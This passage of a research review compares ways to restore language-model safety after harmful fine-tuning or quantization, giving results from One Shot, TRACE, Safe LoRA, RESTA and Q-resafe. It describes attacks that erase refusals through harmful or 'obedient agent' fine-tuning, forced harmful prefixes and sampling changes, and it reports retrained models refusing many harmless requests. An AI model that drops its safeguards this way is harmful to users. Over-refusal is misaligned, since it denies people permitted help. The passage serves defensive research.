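The loss falls toward zero as the refusal becomes certain. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 or 50 examples of refusals to restore the behavior, and another group needed only one.

### Repair with a single refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models by training each on a single example, a question about bypassing system security checks with a short refusal as the reply. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the data). The repair took about a minute of GPU time on a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair, in percent.

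| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100 → 17.0 | 100 → 10.6 |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
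| GSM8K and 100 harmful examples | 93.6 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 17.3 | 96.4 → 10.0 |

The repair hardly affected what the models had learned. In the last row, accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84.7% for Llama and fell by 0.1 points for the other two. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten to repair GPT-4.1. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, the model's ASR was 96.4%, and the repair reduced it to 0%.

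An attacker who knew the repair example could try to block the repair by adding the same question, with a harmful answer, to the fine-tuning data, but this made almost no difference to the results. The repair also worked on models that had learned to open with a refusal and then comply. Zhang, He and colleagues report similar results for models with a hidden trigger.

Mistral and Qwen ended somewhat below their original attack success rates, but well above zero. If the example had taught every model to refuse everything, Mistral's rate should have fallen much further. The pattern fits the view that a little training reactivates safety behaviour the model already had, so one example probably can't make a weakly aligned model very safe. However, the main tests didn't measure over-refusal. *TRACE* also retested the method and found much worse results, with the share of safe answers after repair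 ranging from 2% to 100%.

### The aligned model behind the example

A single refusal seems to need no reference beyond itself, but an aligned model helped both to write it and to choose it. Zhang, He and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. They then looked for the selection of examples, w, that minimizes

KL(aligned ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(fine-tuned ‖ repaired) on task requests + λ‖w‖²

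The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' token probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. The first term favours examples that make the repaired model respond to harmful requests as the aligned checkpoint would. The second term favours examples that leave the model's behaviour on the task unchanged, and the last penalizes large selections. If one refusal example gives divergences of 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives 0.2 and 0.1, the second example is better because its total is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

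The search requires the aligned checkpoint, harmful requests and task data. The researchers repeated the selection with three public safety datasets and with answers from four other models to test how much the source of the refusal mattered.

| Source of the example | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three public datasets | 0.0 | 14.1–19.6 | 10.2–11.7 |
| Llama, Mistral, Qwen or GPT-4.1 | 0.0–0.9 | 15.8–17.0 | 9.8–10.6 |

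Even Mistral, the least safe of these models, produced a refusal that worked. But Zhang, He and colleagues used their selection method in these tests, so the results don't show that the aligned checkpoint was unnecessary.

Another of their experiments suggests that careful selection helps but isn't essential. They damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat until its ASR was 95.2%, then tried retraining it on each of 14 refusals separately. Every one reduced the ASR to 16.4% or less. Three that they describe as general reduced it to between 0% and 0.3%, while refusals about particular kinds of harm left it between 0.6% and 16.4%. The label "general" doesn't explain much of this difference, since one of those three is a refusal of the question about security checks, and the least effective of the 14 is a refusal of a request for malware.

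Someone without the aligned checkpoint could therefore reuse the published example or write another one. They would still need a way to check whether the repair had worked, and they wouldn't know how safe the model was originally.

### Why one example might be enough

For each weight matrix, the gradient that guides training is a matrix of the same shape. Singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with a strength σ. The share of the gradient in the strongest k directions is

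(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

For example, if the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, the first direction accounts for 9/11, or 82%. Zhang, He and colleagues examined four open models and found that 20 directions accounted for 86 to 95% of the gradient from a refusal, although most of the matrices could have thousands of directions.

They then repaired models by changing the weights only along the strongest directions. They conclude that 20 directions are enough to restore safety, although their appendix reports that refusal nearly matched its original level with 50. When they multiplied the weight change by less than 0.8, many harmful answers remained, and above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests.

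The small number of directions is not very surprising, because each token in a training example contributes at most one direction to a matrix's gradient. An example of a few dozen tokens therefore can't produce more than a few dozen directions, whether or not it is about safety.

The similarity between refusals is better evidence. The directions from a single general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from the average gradient of all 256 examples, where 1 is complete overlap. If most refusals push the weights in nearly the same way, training on one can restore much of the safety that training on many would. A comparison with harmless examples would make this more convincing, because they share the chat format and might also overlap.

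Zhang, He and colleagues also prove a bound on the training time. Under their assumptions, the number of steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum L* grows in proportion to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log((L₀ − L*)/ε)

L₀ is the starting loss, ℓ is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and μ describes how steep the loss remains as it approaches the minimum. The effective rank r is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one, so curvatures of 10, 1 and 1 give an r of 1.2. The formula does not include the number of parameters, which fits the finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. However, the theorem is about the loss on the training example, so it can't explain why a model that has learned one refusal also refuses other requests.

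### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one answer to imitate. Preference training gives it two answers to the same request and teaches it to favour the safer one. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduces

loss = −log σ(β [log P(safe)/P₀(safe) − log P(unsafe)/P₀(unsafe)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. P is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

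In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared DPO with five other methods, both for damaging models and for repairing them. They damaged four models with 390 unsafe questions and tested them on other unsafe questions. They also tried damaging models by fine-tuning all the weights.

| Training method | How it works | Unsafe answers, average of four models (%) | Unsafe answers, Gemma 2 (%) |
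|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8 | 2.2 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 59.0 | 8.9 |
| QLoRA | LoRA on a model stored in 4 bits | 54.7 | 11.0 |
| AdaLoRA | LoRA with larger additions where they matter most | 50.1 | 2.4 |
| IA3 | Trains only scaling factors | 36.0 | 2.1 |
| DPO | Compares two answers | 41.6 | 22.6 |
| ORPO | Imitates one answer and compares it with another | 75.4 | 79.6 |
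| Full fine-tuning | Changes all the weights | 71.1 | 51.3 |

Of the six methods, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) did the most damage on average, mainly because it was the only one that badly compromised Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1, LoRA and AdaLoRA did about as much damage as ORPO. A logit lens analysis of Gemma 2 on one harmful prompt showed that apology tokens still appeared in the deep layers after LoRA, but ORPO had replaced them with words related to the harmful act.

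To repair damaged Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled 950 preference pairs from the safe-rlhf dataset and 500 from hh-rlhf. DPO, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, generally restored the most safety, except in Llama models damaged by LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training a model to imitate safe answers makes it overfit to their wording, while training on comparisons teaches a more general preference.

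DPO with safe-rlhf also reduced utility more than any other method. The decline was notable in Llama 3.1, though Gemma 2 changed little. Other methods could reduce utility too. After LoRA retraining with hh-rlhf, a Llama model that IA3 had barely damaged fell from 77.5 to 55.8 in average benchmark score, partly because it became worse at following instructions.

Retraining sometimes made models less safe, as it did with some Llama models mildly damaged by IA3 or DPO, and with Gemma 2 when the earlier attack had failed. This may be because the preferred answers in the retraining datasets only have to be less harmful than the alternatives, so an already safe model could learn to give more harmful answers than before. Retraining on safe-rlhf, which is larger and covers 19 kinds of harm instead of 10, restored more safety than retraining on hh-rlhf.

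In these experiments, DPO's reference model was a frozen copy of the damaged model. It limits how far training moves the model, while the standard of safe behaviour comes entirely from the preference pairs, so this kind of repair doesn't need the aligned checkpoint.

DPO can also fail while appearing to succeed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In the second, the training measurements were almost perfect, but the model refused none of the 16 held-out requests. The loss formula allows this. If the probability of a refusal rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the loss with β = 1 falls almost to zero, but the model still almost never refuses. Anyone repairing a model therefore has to test the answers it writes.

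### Repeated damage and repair

Several people may modify a model on a public platform, some damaging its safety and others repairing it. Zhang, Li and colleagues simulated this with five rounds of damage and repair on Llama 3.1, using ORPO for both. The model was somewhat less unsafe after each attack than after the previous attack, but it was also less safe after each repair than after the previous repair. Its utility declined modestly.

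Damage and repair didn't cancel out even when both used the same questions and answers with only the preferences reversed. This setup gave the best repairs, but a real repairer is unlikely to have the attacker's data. With the hh-rlhf dataset, the first repair reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds the rate settled at about 77% whatever the researchers did.

### Making refusal last beyond the opening

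Refusal examples mostly train the first few tokens of an answer. Bach and colleagues tried to restore safety further into the answer with a method they call targeted completion, which identifies tokens that are more probable under the pretrained base model than under the aligned model. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words, but Bach and colleagues take each one as a sign that safety training didn't fully change the model's behaviour at that point.

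The repair has two stages:

1. Train the damaged model to match the aligned checkpoint's token probabilities on school mathematics problems. This removes much of the general drift from fine-tuning.
2. Train it on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, and on 5,000 mathematics problems. At each position in a harmful answer, penalize the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the aligned one. At the same time, make the model imitate a teacher whose token scores are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's.

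If a token scores 2 in the aligned model and 3 in the base model, the teacher gives it 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. The teacher therefore moves slightly further from the base model than the original safety training did.

Bach and colleagues tested the method on three models they had fine-tuned with LoRA on the harmless Dolly data. The table also gives scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Each cell lists the scores for the original, damaged and repaired models.

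| Model | Harmful answers (%) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 → 25.5 → 1.0 | 45.5 → 39.0 → 46.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 → 24.7 → 0.5 | 56.3 → 44.5 → 54.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 → 21.4 → 0.3 | 37.2 → 32.3 → 35.6 |

The recovery on TruthfulQA suggests the repair restored more than refusal, probably because the model learned to imitate the aligned checkpoint in general. The mathematics scores are less informative because the repair included mathematics training.

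A harder test forced the model to start its reply with the opening of a harmful answer. The repaired model completed 44.5% of the harmful answers, compared with 47.4% for the undamaged model and 73.4% for a model treated with Safe LoRA. The method therefore restored resistance to this attack to roughly its original, weak level. Targeted completion is also the most demanding form of retraining described here, because it requires both the aligned checkpoint and its base model.

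### When more refusals make a model worse

Adding more safety data can make the repair worse. When Zhang, He and colleagues retrained three damaged models with more refusal examples, safety improved little, but accuracy on the models' database-query task fell noticeably. If most refusals push the weights in the same direction, further examples mainly repeat a correction already made.

*DataRx* (2026) found a similar pattern when safety data was part of the original fine-tuning. A few good examples sharply reduced ASR, while larger shares of safety data generally increased over-refusal. They sometimes raised ASR too, possibly because the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests.

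Safety retraining can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Unsafe answers across a broader set of topics fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, rose from 2% to 74%.

Refusal spreads to ordinary prompts because training on one prompt also changes the answers to prompts that the model represents in a similar way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this in a small Qwen2.5 model, whose probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes much of the problem to harmless phrases in harmful requests. A model that learns to refuse "write a script that steals passwords" may start refusing other requests that contain "write a script".

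In the same paper, 248 harmless training examples built around such phrases kept false refusals much lower than about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca did. The number of harmless examples evidently matters less than whether they resemble the harmful ones closely enough for the model to learn where to stop refusing.

### A habit of refusing, or better judgment?

A refusal shows a model what to write without explaining why. In Zhang, He and colleagues' tests, one effective example paired "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the assistant didn't understand the question. The reply doesn't mention harm, yet training on this example cut Llama's attack success rate from 95.5% to 0%. A damaged model that still recognizes harm may need only this kind of reminder. If its ability to recognize harm is damaged too, a reminder to refuse teaches it little.

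*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split safety answers into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the statements alone or on both, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly proposes preference pairs in which the preferred answer is natural and helpful as well as safe, so that training doesn't reinforce a narrow habit of refusing.

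A model can respond safely without refusing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with more requests than they answered harmfully. Retraining that rewards only refusal would also discourage compliant answers that are safe and useful.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts to repair VibeThinker-3B, a model that had become less safe after training for mathematical reasoning. The model was given no example answers to copy. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded its answers, rewarding helpful replies to the harmless prompts and safe replies to the harmful ones, and penalizing harmful content in its written reasoning.

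At each step, the method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model and moves the weights toward the copies that score best. Another term pulls the weights back toward their starting values to protect the model's other skills. VibeThinker's unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the model it was built from. It solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems, which lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull toward the starting values, 13.8% of responses were still unsafe.

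The reward discourages over-refusal, but Latif and colleagues didn't test for it separately. They used the same judge to grade answers in training and in the main safety test. Training also took more work than the small number of prompts suggests, because the model and its altered copies wrote 90,000 answers during it.

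## How do the repairs compare on the same damaged models?

Zhang, He and colleagues report in *Safety at One Shot* that their single-refusal repair fully restored the safety of a Llama-3.1-8B model damaged with 1,000 harmful examples. *TRACE* tested the same repair on the same model after damaging it with 1,000 harmful examples from another dataset, and only 13% of the repaired model's answers to harmful requests were safe. Both results may be correct, because the two studies damaged the model and measured its safety in different ways.

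### Why results from separate papers can't be ranked

A repair looks better when it starts from a less damaged model. In one table of *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), Safe LoRA lowered ASR from about 71% to 53.7%, removing 24.8% of the successful attacks. Another repair, SPLoRA, removed only 13.6% but ended with a lower ASR, 46.8%, because the model it repaired started at 54.1%.

Chance also affects how much safety a model loses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same small Llama model five times on the harmless Dolly dataset, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. Most repair papers damage each model only once, so a nine-point difference between two papers could come from the seed alone.

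The choice of judge can reverse a result. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, had three language models judge the same answers from before and after a repair. For some groups of models, the repair improved safety according to the majority vote but reduced it according to one of the judges. The choice of test questions can do the same. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, training Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics made it safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

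*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) observes that researchers usually test defences in isolation and summarise each with a single number. One shared benchmark, *TamperBench* (2026), includes seven defences, but all of them act before the damaging fine-tuning. For repairs, the best available comparisons come from papers that rerun other groups' methods.

### Six repairs, two models

The comparison in *TRACE* covers five of the repairs described so far, along with the researchers' own. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, usually for five epochs, on three kinds of data:

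- Harmful examples: 100 from Shadow Alignment, 500 from PureBad or 1,000 from SafeRLHF.
- Harmless examples of one task: summarizing dialogues, writing database queries or solving GSM8K mathematics problems.
- Mixtures of each task with PureBad.

They then repaired each model with RESTA, EnchTable, Safe LoRA, Safe Delta, One Shot or TRACE. RESTA and EnchTable add a safety vector, while Safe LoRA and Safe Delta undo selected parts of the fine-tuning. They tested the models on StrongReject, a separate set of harmful requests. The safety rate is the percentage of answers that a safety classifier rated safe. The table gives this rate for Llama, then for Qwen, and the last column gives its range over the six mixtures.

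| Repair | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 / 3 | 10 / 5 | 11 / 2 | 1–20 |
| RESTA | 99 / 10 | 15 / 3 | 8 / 3 | 4–50 |
| EnchTable | 100 / 10 | 16 / 21 | 10 / 4 | 5–44 |
| Safe LoRA | 18 / 4 | 8 / 53 | 23 / 38 | 68–99 |
| Safe Delta | 18 / 44 | 12 / 15 | 15 / 21 | 98–100 |
| One Shot | 100 / 36 | 67 / 53 | 13 / 2 | 7–47 |
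| TRACE | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94–100 |

When Llama was fine-tuned on 100 examples, RESTA, EnchTable and One Shot repaired it almost completely. When it was fine-tuned on 1,000, they left it about as unsafe as with no repair, and Safe LoRA, the best of the older methods, made only 23% of its answers safe. Qwen was harder to repair. Even when it was fine-tuned on only 100 examples, none of the older methods made half of its answers safe.

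The three harmful datasets differ in content as well as size, so these results don't show that the number of examples caused the difference. In a further test, Qwen was trained on the same 100 harmful examples for 30 epochs instead of five. One Shot's safety rate fell from 36% to 23%, but Safe Delta's rose from 44% to 83%.

*TRACE* suggests that Safe Delta intervenes more when fine-tuning has changed the weights more. This would also explain why it succeeds on the mixtures, where the task examples add to the total change. If *TRACE* is right, Safe Delta can miss a small but harmful change and remove much of a large one, including the useful part.

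### What a stronger repair costs

The task scores support that explanation. Safe Delta made at least 98% of answers safe on every mixture, but it cut the Llama model's GSM8K accuracy from 40% to 2%. Safe LoRA cut the same model's score for summarizing dialogues from 47% to 8%. RESTA and EnchTable preserved the task scores on the mixtures but restored little safety.

Removing part of the fine-tuning sometimes improved task accuracy. When Qwen had been fine-tuned on the mixture with GSM8K, Safe Delta raised its accuracy from 59% to 78%. *TRACE* suggests that its fine-tuning had damaged the original model's mathematical skills. Its Llama model solved 55% of GSM8K problems after training on harmless mathematics examples, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues measured 76.7% in the original model and 84.9% after their own training. The two groups scored answers differently, but the gap is large. A repair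 that leaves task accuracy unchanged may therefore also preserve a loss of skill.

*TRACE* also tested the effect of using one repair strength for every customer. It applied each repair to two customers' models, one trained on the 500 harmful examples and the other on harmless dialogue summaries, and varied the strength used for both. As RESTA's coefficient increased, the first model's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the second model's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. The other three methods with an adjustable strength also forced a trade-off between the two customers. Choosing the strength separately for each model would partly avoid this trade-off, but only if the company could score every customer's task.

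### How TRACE trains its patch

RESTA's safety vector comes from a single unsafe copy, whereas TRACE trains a patch on a model while that model is gradually losing its safety:

1. Start with the aligned model and an empty LoRA adapter, which will become the patch.
2. Switch the patch off. Train the model's own weights on a few harmful examples and a few ordinary ones, so that it becomes slightly more damaged.
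3. Freeze those weights and switch the patch on. Train only the patch, using refusals of harmful requests and good answers to ordinary ones.
4. Return to step 2 with the more damaged model and the partly trained patch, and repeat.
5. Discard the damaged model and keep the patch. Add it to any model that someone later fine-tunes from the same aligned model.

If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the increasingly damaged models and φ is the patch, the aim is to find one φ that makes

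loss(θ₁ + φ) + loss(θ₂ + φ) + … + loss(θₜ + φ)

as small as possible. The loss is low when the patched model refuses harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones well. The procedure only approximates this aim, because each update to the patch uses just the current stage of damage.

*TRACE* used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples and paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training a patch for Llama took about 21 minutes. Adding it to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for RESTA and 7 minutes for EnchTable.

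The patch brought safety rates to between 94 and 100% in all the tests in the table and changed task scores by at most 1.7 points. When harmful fine-tuning was extended to as many as 30 epochs, the patch's lowest safety rate was 98.7%, about 75 points above the next best method in that test.

The TRACE patch needed training on many stages of damage. A patch trained only on the undamaged model reached a safety rate of 16%, and one trained only on the most damaged stage reached 9%, no better than no repair. When the researchers added the full TRACE patch to the weights in place of RESTA's safety vector, the trade-off between the two customers almost disappeared, with a safety rate of 97.8% and a summary score of 46.3%. RESTA's poor result therefore came mainly from its vector, not from the method of adding a correction to the weights.

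### How strong is the evidence for TRACE?

The researchers who designed TRACE also ran the comparison and chose the settings for its competitors. They report choosing those settings carefully, and they used RESTA at twice its original strength, which should have improved RESTA's safety score. Safe LoRA was at a disadvantage because it was designed for LoRA updates, and this test changed all the weights. Authors' own methods tend to win such comparisons. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, the authors' method, NeWTral, won with an ASR of 10.5%.

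A bigger concern is that the safety classifier can rate harmless output unsafe, so a low safety rate can mean that a model is broken. When *TRACE* left ordinary examples out of either half of the training, the patched model only repeated certain tokens. This can't help anyone cause harm, but the classifier rated only 3 to 5% of the answers safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes the same problem in a model that answered harmful requests with single letters, many of which the classifier rated unsafe.

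*TRACE* also reports scores from a second judge, GPT-5.6, for some models. GPT-5.6 found that the model damaged with 500 harmful examples still refused 58% of harmful requests, whereas the classifiers had rated at most 10% of answers safe after the same damage. TRACE worked by both measures, with refusal rates of 94 to 100% according to GPT-5.6. But the paper reports second scores only for TRACE and the unrepaired models, so the other methods' low rates depend entirely on the classifiers.

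The researchers didn't measure over-refusal, a likely side effect of training a patch on thousands of copies of one refusal. The patch barely changed the original Llama model's MMLU score, from 68.3% to 68.0%, but a multiple-choice test is a poor way to detect over-refusal. The researchers leave borderline requests and adaptive attacks to future work. In one such attack, a customer would submit many fine-tuning jobs to find one that the patch fails to repair. The researchers consider this too expensive to be practical, but they didn't test it.

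Training the patch also requires the aligned checkpoint, and the patch is meant only for models fine-tuned from that checkpoint.

### A different order in the One Shot paper

Zhang, He and colleagues ran their own comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on harmless database queries. Most of the methods act before or during fine-tuning. The table shows the three that repair the model afterward and the two strongest of the others. The task score measures word overlap with the correct query.

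| Method | When it acts | ASR (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4 | 99.4 |
| Antidote, which deletes harmful weights | After | 10.8 | 92.5 |
| Resetting selected weights to their aligned values | After | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| Penalty on changes to the first tokens | During | 3.3 | 98.5 |
| STAR-DSS, which adjusts training token by token | During | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| One Shot | After | 0.0 | 99.4 |

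One Shot came first in this comparison, but several methods beat it in many of the *TRACE* tests. One Shot is the only method that appears in both comparisons, so the two can't be combined into a single ranking. TRACE might do no better than One Shot on this lightly damaged model, and Antidote might do better or worse than RESTA on a heavily damaged one.

The severity of the damage probably explains much of the difference. Before repair, the Llama-2 model answered 15.4% of harmful requests harmfully, while the models in *TRACE* gave unsafe answers at least 80% of the time. One Shot always makes the same small correction, training on one example for ten epochs. *TRACE* damaged its models with five epochs on 1,000 harmful examples, which is 5,000 examples' worth of training, and used a learning rate two and a half times that of the One Shot repair. If this moved the weights much further, ten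 passes over one refusal may not have been enough to bring them back. One Shot's decline on Qwen after longer training fits this explanation.

Severity can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, He and colleagues also repaired models with ASRs close to 100%. The two groups used different harmful examples, test requests and judges, and neither separated the effects of these choices. The groups also disagree about how much the repair harms performance. In *TRACE*, One Shot cut Llama's accuracy on database queries from 81% to 19%, while Zhang, He and colleagues found no loss on the same task. *TRACE* compares the structure of the queries instead of their words, a stricter test that could reveal errors word overlap misses.

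### Retests of RESTA and Safe LoRA

Han and Takahashi tested RESTA on eight public models from the Llama-3.2-1B family, most of them fine-tuned by other people. At its original strength, RESTA raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100, just above the original instruct model's 55.8. This gain was much smaller than RESTA's designers reported. The score for accepting harmless requests rose from 30.0 to 31.6, and general ability fell by only half a point. Han and Takahashi's own method raised safety further, to 59.3, but made the models accept fewer harmless requests. The two methods tied when scores were averaged over four kinds of test.

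Two groups with no competing repair of their own have retested Safe LoRA. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the safest version for Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% of answers harmful. Safe LoRA improved both safety and accuracy on a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, but worsened both on a larger Qwen3 model trained on science questions.

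Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, applied Safe LoRA to models fine-tuned on three harmless tasks in sequence. In Llama-3-8B, the repair lowered ASR from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original model had an ASR of 5.8% and refused 72.4% of those harmless requests. Safe LoRA therefore moved the model a little over halfway back to its original behaviour on both measures, so it regained some excessive caution as well as some safety.

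On Mistral-7B, the same threshold didn't reduce ASR. In a separate run with the highest threshold, ASR fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how much task skill remained after either repair.

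## How is safety restored after quantization or merging?

After quantization or merging, the person repairing the model usually still has the original models. Someone who makes a 4-bit copy starts from the full-precision model, and someone who merges a mathematics model into a chat model starts with both. After fine-tuning, by contrast, they may have only the damaged model and a guess about where it came from. Going back to the undamaged original would restore safety but lose the smaller file or the new skill, so a useful repair has to transfer the original's safety to the changed model while keeping the benefit of the change.

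### How much safety quantization removes

*Q-resafe* applied four quantization methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ rounds the weights without further training. The other three also train on example data. AQLM fine-tunes the model after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains LoRA matrices on a quantized model. Their training examples were harmless chats, ten "obedient agent" conversations or ten openly harmful answers.

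The table gives the ASR in percent, first at 4 bits and then at 8 bits. Before quantization, the ASR was 0.3% for Llama-2 and 9.2% for Gemma.

| Model and method | Harmless data | "Obedient agent" data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, AQLM | 18.5 / 17.1 | 75.5 / 73.3 | 77.4 / 75.3 |
| Llama-2, LLM-QAT | 16.9 / 15.1 | 82.9 / 76.1 | 71.2 / 65.4 |
| Llama-2, QLoRA | 42.3 / 41.7 | 83.4 / 76.7 | 85.3 / 83.2 |
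| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3 / 23.7 | 69.9 / 60.4 | 55.4 / 53.8 |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7 / 18.4 | 68.4 / 63.5 | 52.9 / 50.1 |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4 / 37.1 | 68.6 / 64.0 | 61.3 / 58.9 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 never added more than 10 points, whereas replacing the harmless data with either of the other kinds always added more than 20. Most of the damage in this table therefore probably comes from the training rather than the rounding. *Q-resafe* also lists an ASR of 50.0% for a full-precision Llama-2 trained on ten harmful examples, which supports this explanation. But Qi and colleagues published the same figure in 2023, so it may not come from a matched test.

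AWQ is a better test of rounding alone. Because AWQ was run without training examples, *Q-resafe* attacks the 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-2 by changing how the model samples its words, for instance by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. These changes weaken the original model too. Under one setting, the copy had an ASR of 42.4% and the original 25.1%. At a temperature of 0.95, the copy scored 37.1% and the original 29.8%. The original's much lower ASR of 0.3% comes from a different test, so it isn't comparable with the copy's 42.4%.

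Across the six settings, 4-bit rounding added 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama-2 and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma. This is a real loss of safety, but it would hardly have shown up in an ordinary quality check. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the 4-bit Llama-2 scored 6.51 and the original 6.65.

### Would any small disturbance do the same?

Rounding slightly changes almost every weight, and any change of that size might weaken refusal. Kaya tested this on three models with three to four billion parameters, building versions of each affected model in which the rounding errors were just as large but arranged differently. Some had the errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, some had random noise instead, and one had every error reversed, so that a weight of 0.37 that had been rounded up to 0.40 became 0.34.

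Two of the real 4-bit copies had shifted, in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% at full precision. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The shuffled and random errors changed these rates by only +0.4 and −1.1 points on average. The reversed errors moved the rates the other way, by −3.0 and +3.7 points, although neither change was significant by itself. Halving or doubling the real error changed the behaviour roughly in proportion.

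The Llama copy had not become better at recognizing harm. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

The effect depends on the particular rounding errors, so two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for personal computers, shifted neither. Someone with a bad copy may find it easier to quantize the original again by another method than to retrain.

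There is no reliable way to tell in advance which quantized copy will be good. Neither the number of bits nor the copy's skill at predicting ordinary text predicted the shifts in compliance. A version of Llama with half the rounding error predicted text almost as well as the original but was already 5.8 points less compliant. Kaya therefore advises testing each copy against its original on the same prompts. The comparison should be between overall rates, because the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of individual prompts even for the 8-bit copies, whose overall rates didn't change significantly.

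A single refusal rate can also miss part of the damage. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, AWQ raised compliance with deceptive requests by 2.7 points but lowered compliance with plainly unsafe ones by 3.7. With 300 prompts per test, differences this small could be chance. The 11-point rise in deception after plain 4-bit rounding is less likely to be. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but 42% of its answers had become incoherent and repetitive, which may have made the judge's ratings unreliable.

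*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found a similar split between skill and safety in five models that might run on hospital computers. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell only from 59.6% to 58.9%, while its refusals of harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often. At 8 bits, there was little change in either accuracy or refusal.

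### Q-resafe: learning from the full-precision model

The repair proposed in *Q-resafe* uses the original model as a teacher.

1. Give each prompt to the full-precision model and to the quantized copy. Label the first model's answer as preferred and the copy's as rejected.
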